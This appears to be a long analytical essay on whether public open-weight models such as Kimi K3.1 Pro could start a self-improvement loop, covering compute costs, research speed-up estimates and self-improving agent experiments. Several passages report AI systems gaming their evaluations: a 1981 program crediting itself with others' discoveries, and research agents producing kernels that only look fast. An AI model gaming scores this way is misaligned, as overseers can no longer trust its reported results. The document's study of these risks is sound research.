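Claude Opus 4.6 is a cautious baseline for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is very probably at least as good in general. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, ten months before December, which matches the longest estimate of this year's open-weight lag. Even the older Kimi K3 beat the later Claude Opus 4.8 in the nanoGPT speedrun. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.6 by late 2025, which would put the model's speed-up between 1.1 and 1.3.

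METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6 in the company's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with vague questions, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. Anthropic's progress over the following months suggests that this objection was right.

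A lag of four to eight months is more likely than ten, and would make the best public models in December about as capable as closed models on sale between April and August. AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro hacks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, fits that range. Anthropic's staff had probably been using models of that level since the spring, when the speed-up in the table is 1.5 to 1.8. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from around the start of September, by which time Anthropic's private estimate was close to 2. But open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public indices, so the index probably overstates how capable K3.1 Pro is.

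A reasonable guess is therefore that K3.1 Pro could make a laboratory like Anthropic work 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it would with no AI. METR's survey offers a partial check, because most of its respondents worked outside the AI companies and used tools that anyone could buy. Respondents reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Raising those figures to the same power of 0.55 gives a research speedup of about 1.2 to 1.5 times.

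Timing is one of several weak points in this inference. Laboratories use models before they sell them, so the speed-up in a given month comes from a better model than the public could buy at the time. METR dealt with this by dating each model from the day that most Anthropic employees could use it. Outsiders rarely know those dates, and matching speed-ups to models by release date would credit a public model with gains that came from its unreleased successor. But people take months to learn how to use a new model well. Someone who adopts K3.1 Pro now can copy working habits that Anthropic's staff were still inventing in the spring, and might get more out of a model of the same ability than the staff did then.

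A laboratory's tools are harder to copy than its habits. Anthropic's researchers use AI inside a system of code, data and automated tests that the company has built up over years, and an agent is more useful where it can run an experiment and check the result without waiting for a person. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get that system. Laboratories can also run far more copies of a model and let each one work for longer. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that they have roughly 10,000 times as much computing power. That is a rough estimate, but even a much smaller difference would matter, because the power rule assumes that a laboratory has enough chips to test its researchers' extra ideas.

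A public model may also match an older closed model on an index without matching it at the work that sped up the laboratory. Kimi K3, for example, has a high general rank but did not rank high on Vals AI's post-training task. If Anthropic gained most from skills of that kind, a public model would speed up research less than the dates suggest. Nobody has directly measured the speed-up from an open-weight model. A laboratory could do so by having some of its teams use only such a model for a month.

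All of these estimates come from a single company, and they measure how much AI speeds up research rather than how much research gets done. A small group that works 1.8 times as fast still produces far less than a frontier laboratory. Even with all its staff and chips, Anthropic still depended on human researchers when it used the model, so a small group with the same model is very unlikely to start an accelerating loop.

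The argument is much weaker for a large developer such as Moonshot AI, which has its own researchers and tools and enough chips to train K3. Anthropic's progress sped up while its staff were using models of roughly this ability, which they then used to help build better ones. If that was the start of a loop, a well-equipped company might be able to start one from today's public models.

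## The compute and know-how a loop needs besides the weights

Anthropic's staff sped up their research with models about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they also had large clusters, private code and years of unpublished results. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets only a small part of that.

| Input | What the K3 release supplies | What the user still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run copies | Nothing | At least eight of the newest chips |
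| Computation for experiments | Nothing | Anything from a few chips to a large cluster |
| Data and training environments | A sandbox system and an account of how Moonshot AI collected its data | The data and the practice tasks |
| Research code | Parts of the training infrastructure | The full training code |
| Unpublished methods | A technical report | Whatever Moonshot AI and the closed laboratories kept back |

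### How many agents 1,000 chips can run

Even one copy of K3 needs a lot of hardware, because the chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory, not just the 104 billion active at each step. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. The guide to SGLang, a similar program, lists 16 H200s or 32 H100s.

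One copy can serve many agents at once, because the chips process requests in batches. The number depends on the type of chip and on how much text each agent has to keep in view. The vendor OpenZeka ran 64 simultaneous requests on eight B300s, but with very short prompts. The cloud company Lambda ran 32 on 16 B200s, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* replays real coding-agent sessions, which are closer to research work, and reports about 48 at a time on GB300s. Scaling each result up to 1,000 chips gives:

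| Test | Chips per copy | Requests per copy | Agents on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenZeka | 8 B300 | 64 | 8,000 | 28 |
| SemiAnalysis | 16 GB300 (assumed) | 48 | about 3,000 | 107 |
| Lambda | 16 B200 | 32 | about 2,000 | 9 |

About 3,000 agents is a reasonable middle estimate. It assumes that the whole cluster is GB300s, that each copy of the model runs on 16 of them, that each agent uses one session, and that every chip works and is used only for this. The weakest assumption is the 16 chips per copy, because SemiAnalysis does not state how many chips shared the 48 sessions. If it was eight, the cluster could run 6,000 agents, and if it was a full rack of 72, only about 600. Agents on long projects would also need more memory, which would lower the number. The cloud company CoreWeave found that performance on GB200s dropped sharply beyond 16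 simultaneous long requests, and that GB300s could handle about twice as many. But agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, so more of them could share the same chips.

The estimate should also hold for K3.1 Pro, which the cloud company Spheron says has a checkpoint of the same size. It does not hold for older chips. SemiAnalysis found that each copy of the model on H200s could sustain only about one coding session at the same speed. With 16 chips per copy, 1,000 H200s would run about 60 fast agents.

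Based on SemiAnalysis's figures, each GB300 costs its owner about $2.30 an hour, or roughly $20 million a year for 1,000. Renting them would probably cost more.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how much research they would do. Forethought warns that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of a human expert's. At a thousand seconds to one, 3,000 agents would do the work of three experts. Forethought also estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so a frontier developer could run around a hundred times as many agents as this cluster.

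### What experiments cost

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon laboratory are developing a benchmark called the OpenRSI Index. Its three published sample tasks, in which an agent takes over part of a real model-development project, give an idea of what serious experiments cost. The dollar figures below assume that an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

| Task | H100-hours per run | Cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
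|---|---|---|---|
| Design an optimiser for pretraining | 18,432 | $37,000 | 18 hours |
| Create reinforcement-learning tasks for a 122-billion-parameter model | 20,864 | $42,000 | 21 hours |
| Train an image generator on 10 million images | 5,815 | $12,000 | 6 hours |

A well-funded university group could pay for a few such runs, and the owner of 1,000 H100s could do more than 400 of the most expensive ones in a year. But these runs are small by the standards of a frontier laboratory. In the optimiser task, the agent tests its idea on six models of increasing size, and the largest has 2.5 billion parameters, about a thousandth of K3's total. Testing the idea once on all six models uses four-fifths of the compute on the largest.

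Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. If a model like K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), and each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the final training run would take about 13 million H100-hours. That is more than 600 times as much compute as the largest OpenRSI task, and 1,000 H100s would need about a year and a half to do it. Developers also use more compute for experiments than for final runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that the proportions at Chinese companies were similar.

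Agents and their experiments compete for the same chips. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, each agent had eight H200s for its experiments. If every agent on the 1,000-chip cluster had eight chips for experiments, plus the third of a chip needed to run the agent itself, the cluster would support about 120 agents instead of 3,000. Newer chips are faster, so fewer than eight might be enough, but the speedrun model was tiny, and experiments on larger models would need more. For this kind of research, then, a cluster's owner would run out of chips for experiments long before reaching the number of agents the cluster could otherwise run.

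### Whether scarce compute stops a loop

Many sceptics argue that this shortage would stop an intelligence explosion. AI could supply almost unlimited research labour, but the labour would be of little use without chips to test its ideas. Whether they are right depends on how far extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the usual formula, research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L:

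F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If σ is below 1, scarce compute caps research, however much labour there is. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with γ = 0.5 and everything starting at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
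|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure σ, and it produced both extremes. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

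Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, replacing a company's raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Frontier models grew throughout the period, so each of these experiments needed more and more computing power. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

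The two results have opposite implications for a loop on a fixed set of chips. With σ above 1, the loop accelerates if r is above 1. With σ below 1, it accelerates only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a team of human researchers of constant size would also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1 and r measures the returns to labour and compute together, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, r would have to exceed about 1.8.

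The data cannot show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's research compute that year was about nine times the compute of its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, or at least ask managers how much each would help.

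Forethought has several replies to the argument from scarce compute. As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed cluster can run more experiments of a given kind. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts or stop a run once its result is clear. Research could also move towards scaffolds, prompting and fine-tuning, where experiments need relatively little compute. Forethought accepts that these workarounds might slow progress.

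The first reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers use each efficiency gain to build a more capable model, and have to test the next idea on a model that capable, the number of experiments they can run doesn't grow. The GPT-4 example is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI was predicting how a known recipe would scale. A new method may behave differently at large scale than at small scale.

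*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows how large that difference can be. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and from better balancing model size and the amount of training data. Both changes become more valuable with scale, and together they made up 88% of the gains that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

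The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at an easy target, 29-fold at a harder one and, by extrapolation, 77-fold at the largest scale of 2017. A group that tested it only on very small models would have seen a useful improvement but could easily have missed how important it was. Testing at several sizes, as the OpenRSI optimiser task does, would have shown that the advantage grows with scale. The experiments behind these figures also used small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the bigger gains are extrapolations.

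In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues sketch, a model's ability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help without more chips, so a loop driven by software alone would stall. But they also suggest that existing algorithms may favour large scale because developers expected more chips and had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply. People running a loop with too few chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

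Scarce compute is therefore more likely to slow a loop than to prevent one. It is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders than for laboratories, because outsiders have fewer chips and can't test ideas at the scale where the largest past gains appeared. Their best prospects are in work where small experiments give reliable results.

### Data, code and secret methods

Code is probably the easiest of the missing inputs to replace. Volunteers and companies already publish much of what a user needs to run K3. The company Inferact, for example, trained and released a small model that guesses K3's next few tokens so that K3 can check them together, which raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. AI can also write training code from scratch. Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (2026), a technology news site's survey of Chinese developers, describes a training framework that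 AI wrote for the company ModelBest. It matched Nvidia's established framework after 8 hours and overtook it after two and a half days. By Leiphone's account, three to five top engineers would have needed more than six months.

Data and training environments are harder to replace. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository with tests, in which a model practises and gets a score. Leiphone reports that Moonshot AI created more than 51 million sandboxes from over 1.5 million templates while training and testing K3. A downloader gets the software that creates sandboxes but would have to make the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, this gap is serious, but AI may be able to fill it because building environments is partly programming. According to Leiphone, DeepSeek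 has a system in which agents build environments for training better agents, and it can create about 3 million sandboxes a day using 30,000 processor cores. Automated data production therefore also takes a lot of hardware.

Outsiders can't list the unpublished methods, but their total effect should show up as a gap between what companies get from the same amount of computing. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for that gap in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, progress shared across the field, and the company that made it.

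At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The best models at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Company-specific advantages mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers got the same score with up to 61 times less compute than others. A small group cannot afford frontier-scale training, and the methods it lacks matter most at the scale it can afford.

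The 61-fold figure probably overstates the value of secret research methods. Microsoft was measured as about 60 times as efficient as small developers and DeepSeek as only 2.3 times, which is an implausible ranking of their know-how. The measure also counts gains from good datasets and from stronger models used as teachers, and it may partly reflect training data that happened to suit the test. The data end before long-running agents became common, so they provide little evidence about secret methods in the kind of training that matters most for automated research.

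### Whether secrets keep open models out of the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that nearly all frontier algorithmic progress was happening inside the leading laboratories. Because they had stopped publishing it, Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall much further behind. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …* (2025) replies that the gap between open and frontier models was, if anything, closing, and criticises forecasters for writing detailed scenarios in which open models play almost no part.

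The evidence so far favors the critic. A lag of four to eight months is hard to reconcile with the claim that secrets give laboratories a lead of several years. One reader of the post notes that within months, other developers copied the basic method behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Secrets could still be valuable despite the short lag, because open-weight developers may be learning from the outputs of closed models. That would give them some of the results without the methods, and leave them dependent on other developers' frontier models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also takes a middle position, arguing that secrecy slows other developers down but that they still catch up eventually as long as the field shares some of its progress.

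Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a different reason for leaving open models out. In replies to the post, he accepts that a smaller laboratory might publish a model about a year behind the frontier, but argues that during an intelligence explosion a lag that long would make the model irrelevant. By then, the leading laboratory would have many superintelligent systems that could defend against misuse of the published model.

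That argument assumes that the leading laboratory keeps advancing. If a limit on training stopped progress at the frontier, no such army would exist, and a public model a year behind would soon be close to the best anyone had. Kokotajlo's reply may justify leaving open models out of a story about an unrestrained race, but not out of a plan to stop one. The post similarly argues that a slowdown could make open models more dangerous through misuse, because the world would face them for longer without better AI to defend it.

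### Who could put it all together

An individual can rent eight B300s and run dozens of agents on K3, which costs the hardware's owner somewhat under $20 an hour. But those chips would be busy running the model, so experiments would need more, and a single attempt at the OpenRSI optimiser task would occupy eight H100s for more than three months. An individual could do useful work on scaffolds or small fine-tuning jobs, but could not test ideas at a scale where they would clearly matter to a frontier model. Thousands of individuals could share their results, but they would still need a large cluster for the decisive tests.

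Many companies could afford $20 million a year for 1,000 chips. Their main shortage would be people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research a group could do with unlimited computing if AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest. With L researchers, the ceiling is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how far more work on some research tasks can make up for less on others, and is below 1. With α = 0.9 and no substitution between tasks, ten researchers could do at most the work of 100, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1,000. Reaching it would take far more than 1,000 chips, and the frontier laboratories have thousands of researchers with the same kind of help. A company outside the AI industry is therefore unlikely to start a loop until AI can do very nearly all of the work.

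A government could get both a large cluster and a research staff. *It Is Untenable* suggests that countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea may never train a frontier model themselves but could combine a public one with their own computing power and hacking expertise. Skilled hackers might also steal some of the methods that a download doesn't include. With public weights, the government would not have to train a first model, but it would still need time to turn its chips, recruits and stolen files into a laboratory that can train the next one.

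The companies that make open-weight models have already done that work. Moonshot AI estimates in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* (2026) that better architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, so the company does not depend entirely on other laboratories for new methods. According to Leiphone, Moonshot also runs an agent in its training cluster to detect failures. When a run becomes unstable, the agent chooses one of 26 recovery plans and rolls the training back, which engineers used to get up at night to do.

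In September, Z.ai announced that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had taken two weeks to build the system that serves a related model to customers on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The agent raised the system's throughput to 3.2 times its starting level. The company's founder, Tang Jie, called this a minimal closed loop, in which the model improves the system that runs it. Z.ai plans to make its next major model, GLM-6.0, "fully self-trained", and to spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on this.

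These are the companies' own accounts, and the gains so far are mostly in engineering. A system that serves models at lower cost frees chips for research but doesn't by itself make the next model smarter. Leiphone concludes that no Chinese developer yet trusts AI to change the weights of its main models, and that AI does not yet decide what to train or why. These companies are still the most likely places for a loop to start from models of K3's ability, because they have at least some of every input, though less of some than the American laboratories have.

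They also do not need the public release, since they have their models before anyone can download them. Publishing gets them free outside help. For example, an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, improved Moonshot AI's attention routine for H100s. Within a day, the vLLM team had tested the improvements on newer chips and begun adding them to its software, where Moonshot AI can use them for its next model.

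## Improving a public model without a new frontier training run

Outside programmers are already improving the software that runs Kimi K3, and anyone who has the weights can change the model itself. Premise 2 is true only if no such work can raise a public model to the automation threshold. Users have four main ways to get better results from a released model without repeating its original training.

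| Route | What it changes | Cost compared with the original training | What the next round inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better scaffold | The software around the model | Tiny, sometimes a few dollars | The new software |
| More computation per answer | Nothing lasting | Small, but due again for every answer | Nothing, unless somebody trains on the answers |
| Further training | The weights | Often a small fraction | The new weights |
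| Learning from a stronger model | The weights | The teacher's answers plus a fine-tuning run | The new weights, though further gains need a better teacher |

A model can use extra computation to reason for longer, or to make many attempts from which a program picks the best. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, does not count this as self-improvement, because the next task starts with the same model. But the better answers can become training data. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes an early example, STaR (2022). A model writes out its reasoning on many problems. The training program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and fine-tunes the model on it. The model may then solve in one attempt problems that used to take several.

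Further training also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The OpenRSI reinforcement learning task uses less than 0.2% of the compute estimated earlier for training a model like K3. The same work on K3 would take more compute because K3 is much larger than the OpenRSI model, but probably still far less than training a new model.

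Developers can use this method to train a model for AI research. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to agents that do machine-learning engineering, including the nanoGPT speedrun. In that experiment, the trained agent only proposed changes, and a separate frontier model wrote the code. People would probably have to direct such training for now, because K3 failed to improve the Qwen model in Vals AI's post-training task.

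In distillation, a weaker model learns from a stronger one, so it doesn't have to find good answers by itself. The stronger model's ability roughly limits what the weaker one can learn this way. Distillation could help public models catch up with much of what closed models can do, but to improve further, developers would then need an even stronger model to distill or another source of improvement.

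### Three systems that improve themselves

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, improves the scaffold of a research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on machine-learning and programming tasks until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and runs the new version on the same tasks. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data the research agent cannot see. The inner agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model changed during the experiment.

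AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and tried 99 rewrites of the agent, of which it kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into most prompts. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and works from short summaries, which made typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter on the held-out tests. Shorter prompts can leave more of the budget for experiments.

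Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. These covered programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a weather-forecasting model. The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four, but the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, so the later rewrites did not help on every benchmark. Of two other complete runs, one kept only two rewrites and the other only four.

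Both models in AIDE² are closed, but K3 could probably drive a similar system, since it beat Claude Opus 4.8 in the speedrun. Public models are therefore likely already able to run a bounded loop of this kind.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, which also changes only the scaffold, but for a coding agent and without testing each new version on coding tasks. The experiments mainly used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In each of ten rounds, the model proposes seven changes to the agent's code and writes each as a separate version. It then reads the versions and combines the compatible parts into a new agent. Simple programs check that the new agent runs, and the old one stays in place if it doesn't.

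Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which use test scores to choose which versions to develop further. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Test | Starting agent | ELITE | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a subset | 64.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
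| Polyglot, a subset | 64.0% | 69.3% | 62.7% | 64.7% |

DGM and HGM used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, and they gained almost nothing on the other two tests. ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on those tests, and these gains are a better guide to its general value than its 25.6-point gain on Pro. Each ELITE run cost about $8 and took about five hours.

Part of the large gain on Pro may reflect a poor starting scaffold. When Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the Pro score rose by 11.7 points. This is only weak evidence for that explanation, because the model changed too. The result does show that the technique also helps closed models, so it may not narrow the gap between public models and the frontier, though it could still bring public models closer to the automation threshold.

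In Self-Rewriting, a model changes its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 access to its weights, along with its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. Software blocked all ordinary training. The model had to write short programs that altered the weights, then compare its answers with and without each change.

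The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that the model had not seen. It added 0.5 to a setting that affects how quickly a layer's memory fades, in 48 layers. The original model often failed by running out of tokens, sometimes after repeating one sentence hundreds of times. The edit cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, a slightly larger change than the gain in accuracy. So the model probably got better mainly at finishing its answers, with little or no improvement in its mathematics.

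That edit came from one of eight sessions. Two others produced edits with gains of 4.0 and 0.5 points, though the 0.5-point gain could easily be chance. The model withdrew in the other five. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had ruined it, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they tested each smaller model only once on its own weights.

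In a separate test, the 27-billion-parameter model partly repaired a copy of itself that Fan and colleagues had damaged. It identified the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Its fix to that part alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, but it also changed 19 healthy parts.

### Better at tasks, or better at improving

A feedback loop accelerates only if each system is better than its predecessor at producing the next improvement. Neither a higher coding score nor a series of accepted rewrites shows that this is happening. In AIDE²'s eight-day run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, so none of the improved agents was used to produce the next improvement.

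Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and compared these with three runs led by the production agent. All six runs started from the same research agent. The average final score was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent.

The new agent's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. This might mean it improves agents more efficiently, but three runs per agent are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The step-47 agent had beaten the production agent on two of the held-out benchmarks but showed no clear advantage at improving an agent.

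Self-Rewriting does not test whether an edited model can improve itself further, because every session started from the original weights. Fan and colleagues leave that for future work. The line in their results rises because better edits replaced earlier ones rather than building on them.

ELITE builds on its earlier versions. In the one run that Ren and colleagues followed in detail, the first accepted update raised the score on Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates brought it to 86.7%, though two of them lowered it. The other five rounds produced no usable agent. Nothing in the run suggests that the later agents were better at making improvements, but the slowdown doesn't prove that they were bad at it, because a score in the eighties leaves less room for improvement.

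None of these experiments shows a loop in the required sense. Only AIDE² tested for one directly, and its test could have missed a modest effect.

### Why the gains run out

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The low apples are improvements that the agent is able to find. If λ is their share of all the possible improvements, the share still unpicked is

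λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. People can reach the whole tree, so their spending appears in both terms. Suppose agents work alone, can reach 60% of the apples, and have r_A equal to 1. The first unit of spending finds 38% of all the apples, the second 14% and the third 5%. More spending can never take the total past 60%. Finding more requires a stronger model, a better scaffold or work by people.

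The nanoGPT speedrun has produced both easy and hard improvements. On its best-known track, contestants compete for the shortest training time on eight H100 chips instead of the fewest steps. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026). Some changes took little thought. One contributor saved about 8% by upgrading a software library, and another lowered a setting from 30 to 15.

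Inventing Muon for the contest took original mathematical work. Muon is an optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. It cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it in far larger models. Paired Head Attention, which a contributor invented in January 2026, also had no clear precedent.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and METR rates none of them as deep. *Aster* (2026) lists the gains from three of the systems as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The largest came from the Aster system, which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making the program's kernels use memory more efficiently. Four records are too few to show that AI cannot produce deep ideas, and METR notes that recent human records look fairly similar.

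METR (2026) later measured how much can be spent on agents before people become better value. The agents started from a program close to the record, and METR compared their progress with that of human contributors, who need about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The agents did better at first, but their progress soon flattened. Even the best fell behind after about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of little more than 1%. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, but doubts that a more efficient one would have led to much larger improvements.

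These results look much worse than Claude Fable 5's in the August speedrun. Fable 5 is a newer model and worked on a different track, but it probably also benefited from starting with a program well short of the record, where many easy improvements remained. On Fable 5's track, Prime Intellect found from about 10,000 training runs that agents needed new human records to keep improving.

The agents are improving quickly, however. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) found that agents struggled even to reproduce known speedrun improvements from detailed hints. Where one generation of models plateaus is therefore weak evidence of where the next will.

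### Gamed scores and costly checks

Gains may also level off because a system can raise its score without getting better. This problem is older than language models. Huxiu describes EURISKO, a 1981 program that wrote and rated its own rules. One rule earned nearly the highest rating by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

Ordinary selection can cause a milder form of the same problem. Ren and colleagues tried a variant of ELITE that tested all seven versions in each round and kept the one with the highest score. The variant reached 91.7% on the Pro tasks, higher than ELITE, but only 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the agent it started from. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with the weak transfer of DGM and HGM.

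Hidden tests help reduce cheating by research agents. AIDE² chose its rewrites by scores that the agents could not see. In a separate test with GPU kernels, the cheating rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although nobody had selected for this. The test counted a case as cheating when a kernel looked fast in isolation but lost its advantage in a real training program. Even at the 32% rate, a loop that relied on the visible measurements would have accepted many false improvements.

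Better checks also use more tokens. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many tokens self-improving agents use to improve themselves. In three elaborate methods, checking used 75% to 94% of those tokens. In one series of 89 tasks, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test its old versions and 182 million to do the tasks.

A much simpler agent that kept a short page of notes on its failures matched or beat the accuracy of all three methods in every setting, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the elaborate methods, because each series had only about 100 tasks. If thousands of people used the same improved scaffold, checking it would add a negligible number of tokens per person.

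Sharing helps less with new training methods, which still need large, expensive test runs. Users of public models can therefore improve scaffolds quickly and cheaply, but will make slower progress on training methods that could produce better weights.

### The case for many small gains

The speedrun is also the best argument against dismissing small improvements. METR attributes a factor of about 21 in the overall 31-fold speed-up to shallow and moderate contributions, which took some skill but no major invention. Since the gains multiply, the deeper ideas contributed only another factor of about 1.5.

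Agents can do a lot of that work. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It found about 20 that worked together and reduced the training time by about 11%. Small improvements compound, so 44 successive gains of 1.6% would double the speed. Thousands of people with public models could search for such gains at the same time and share what they found.

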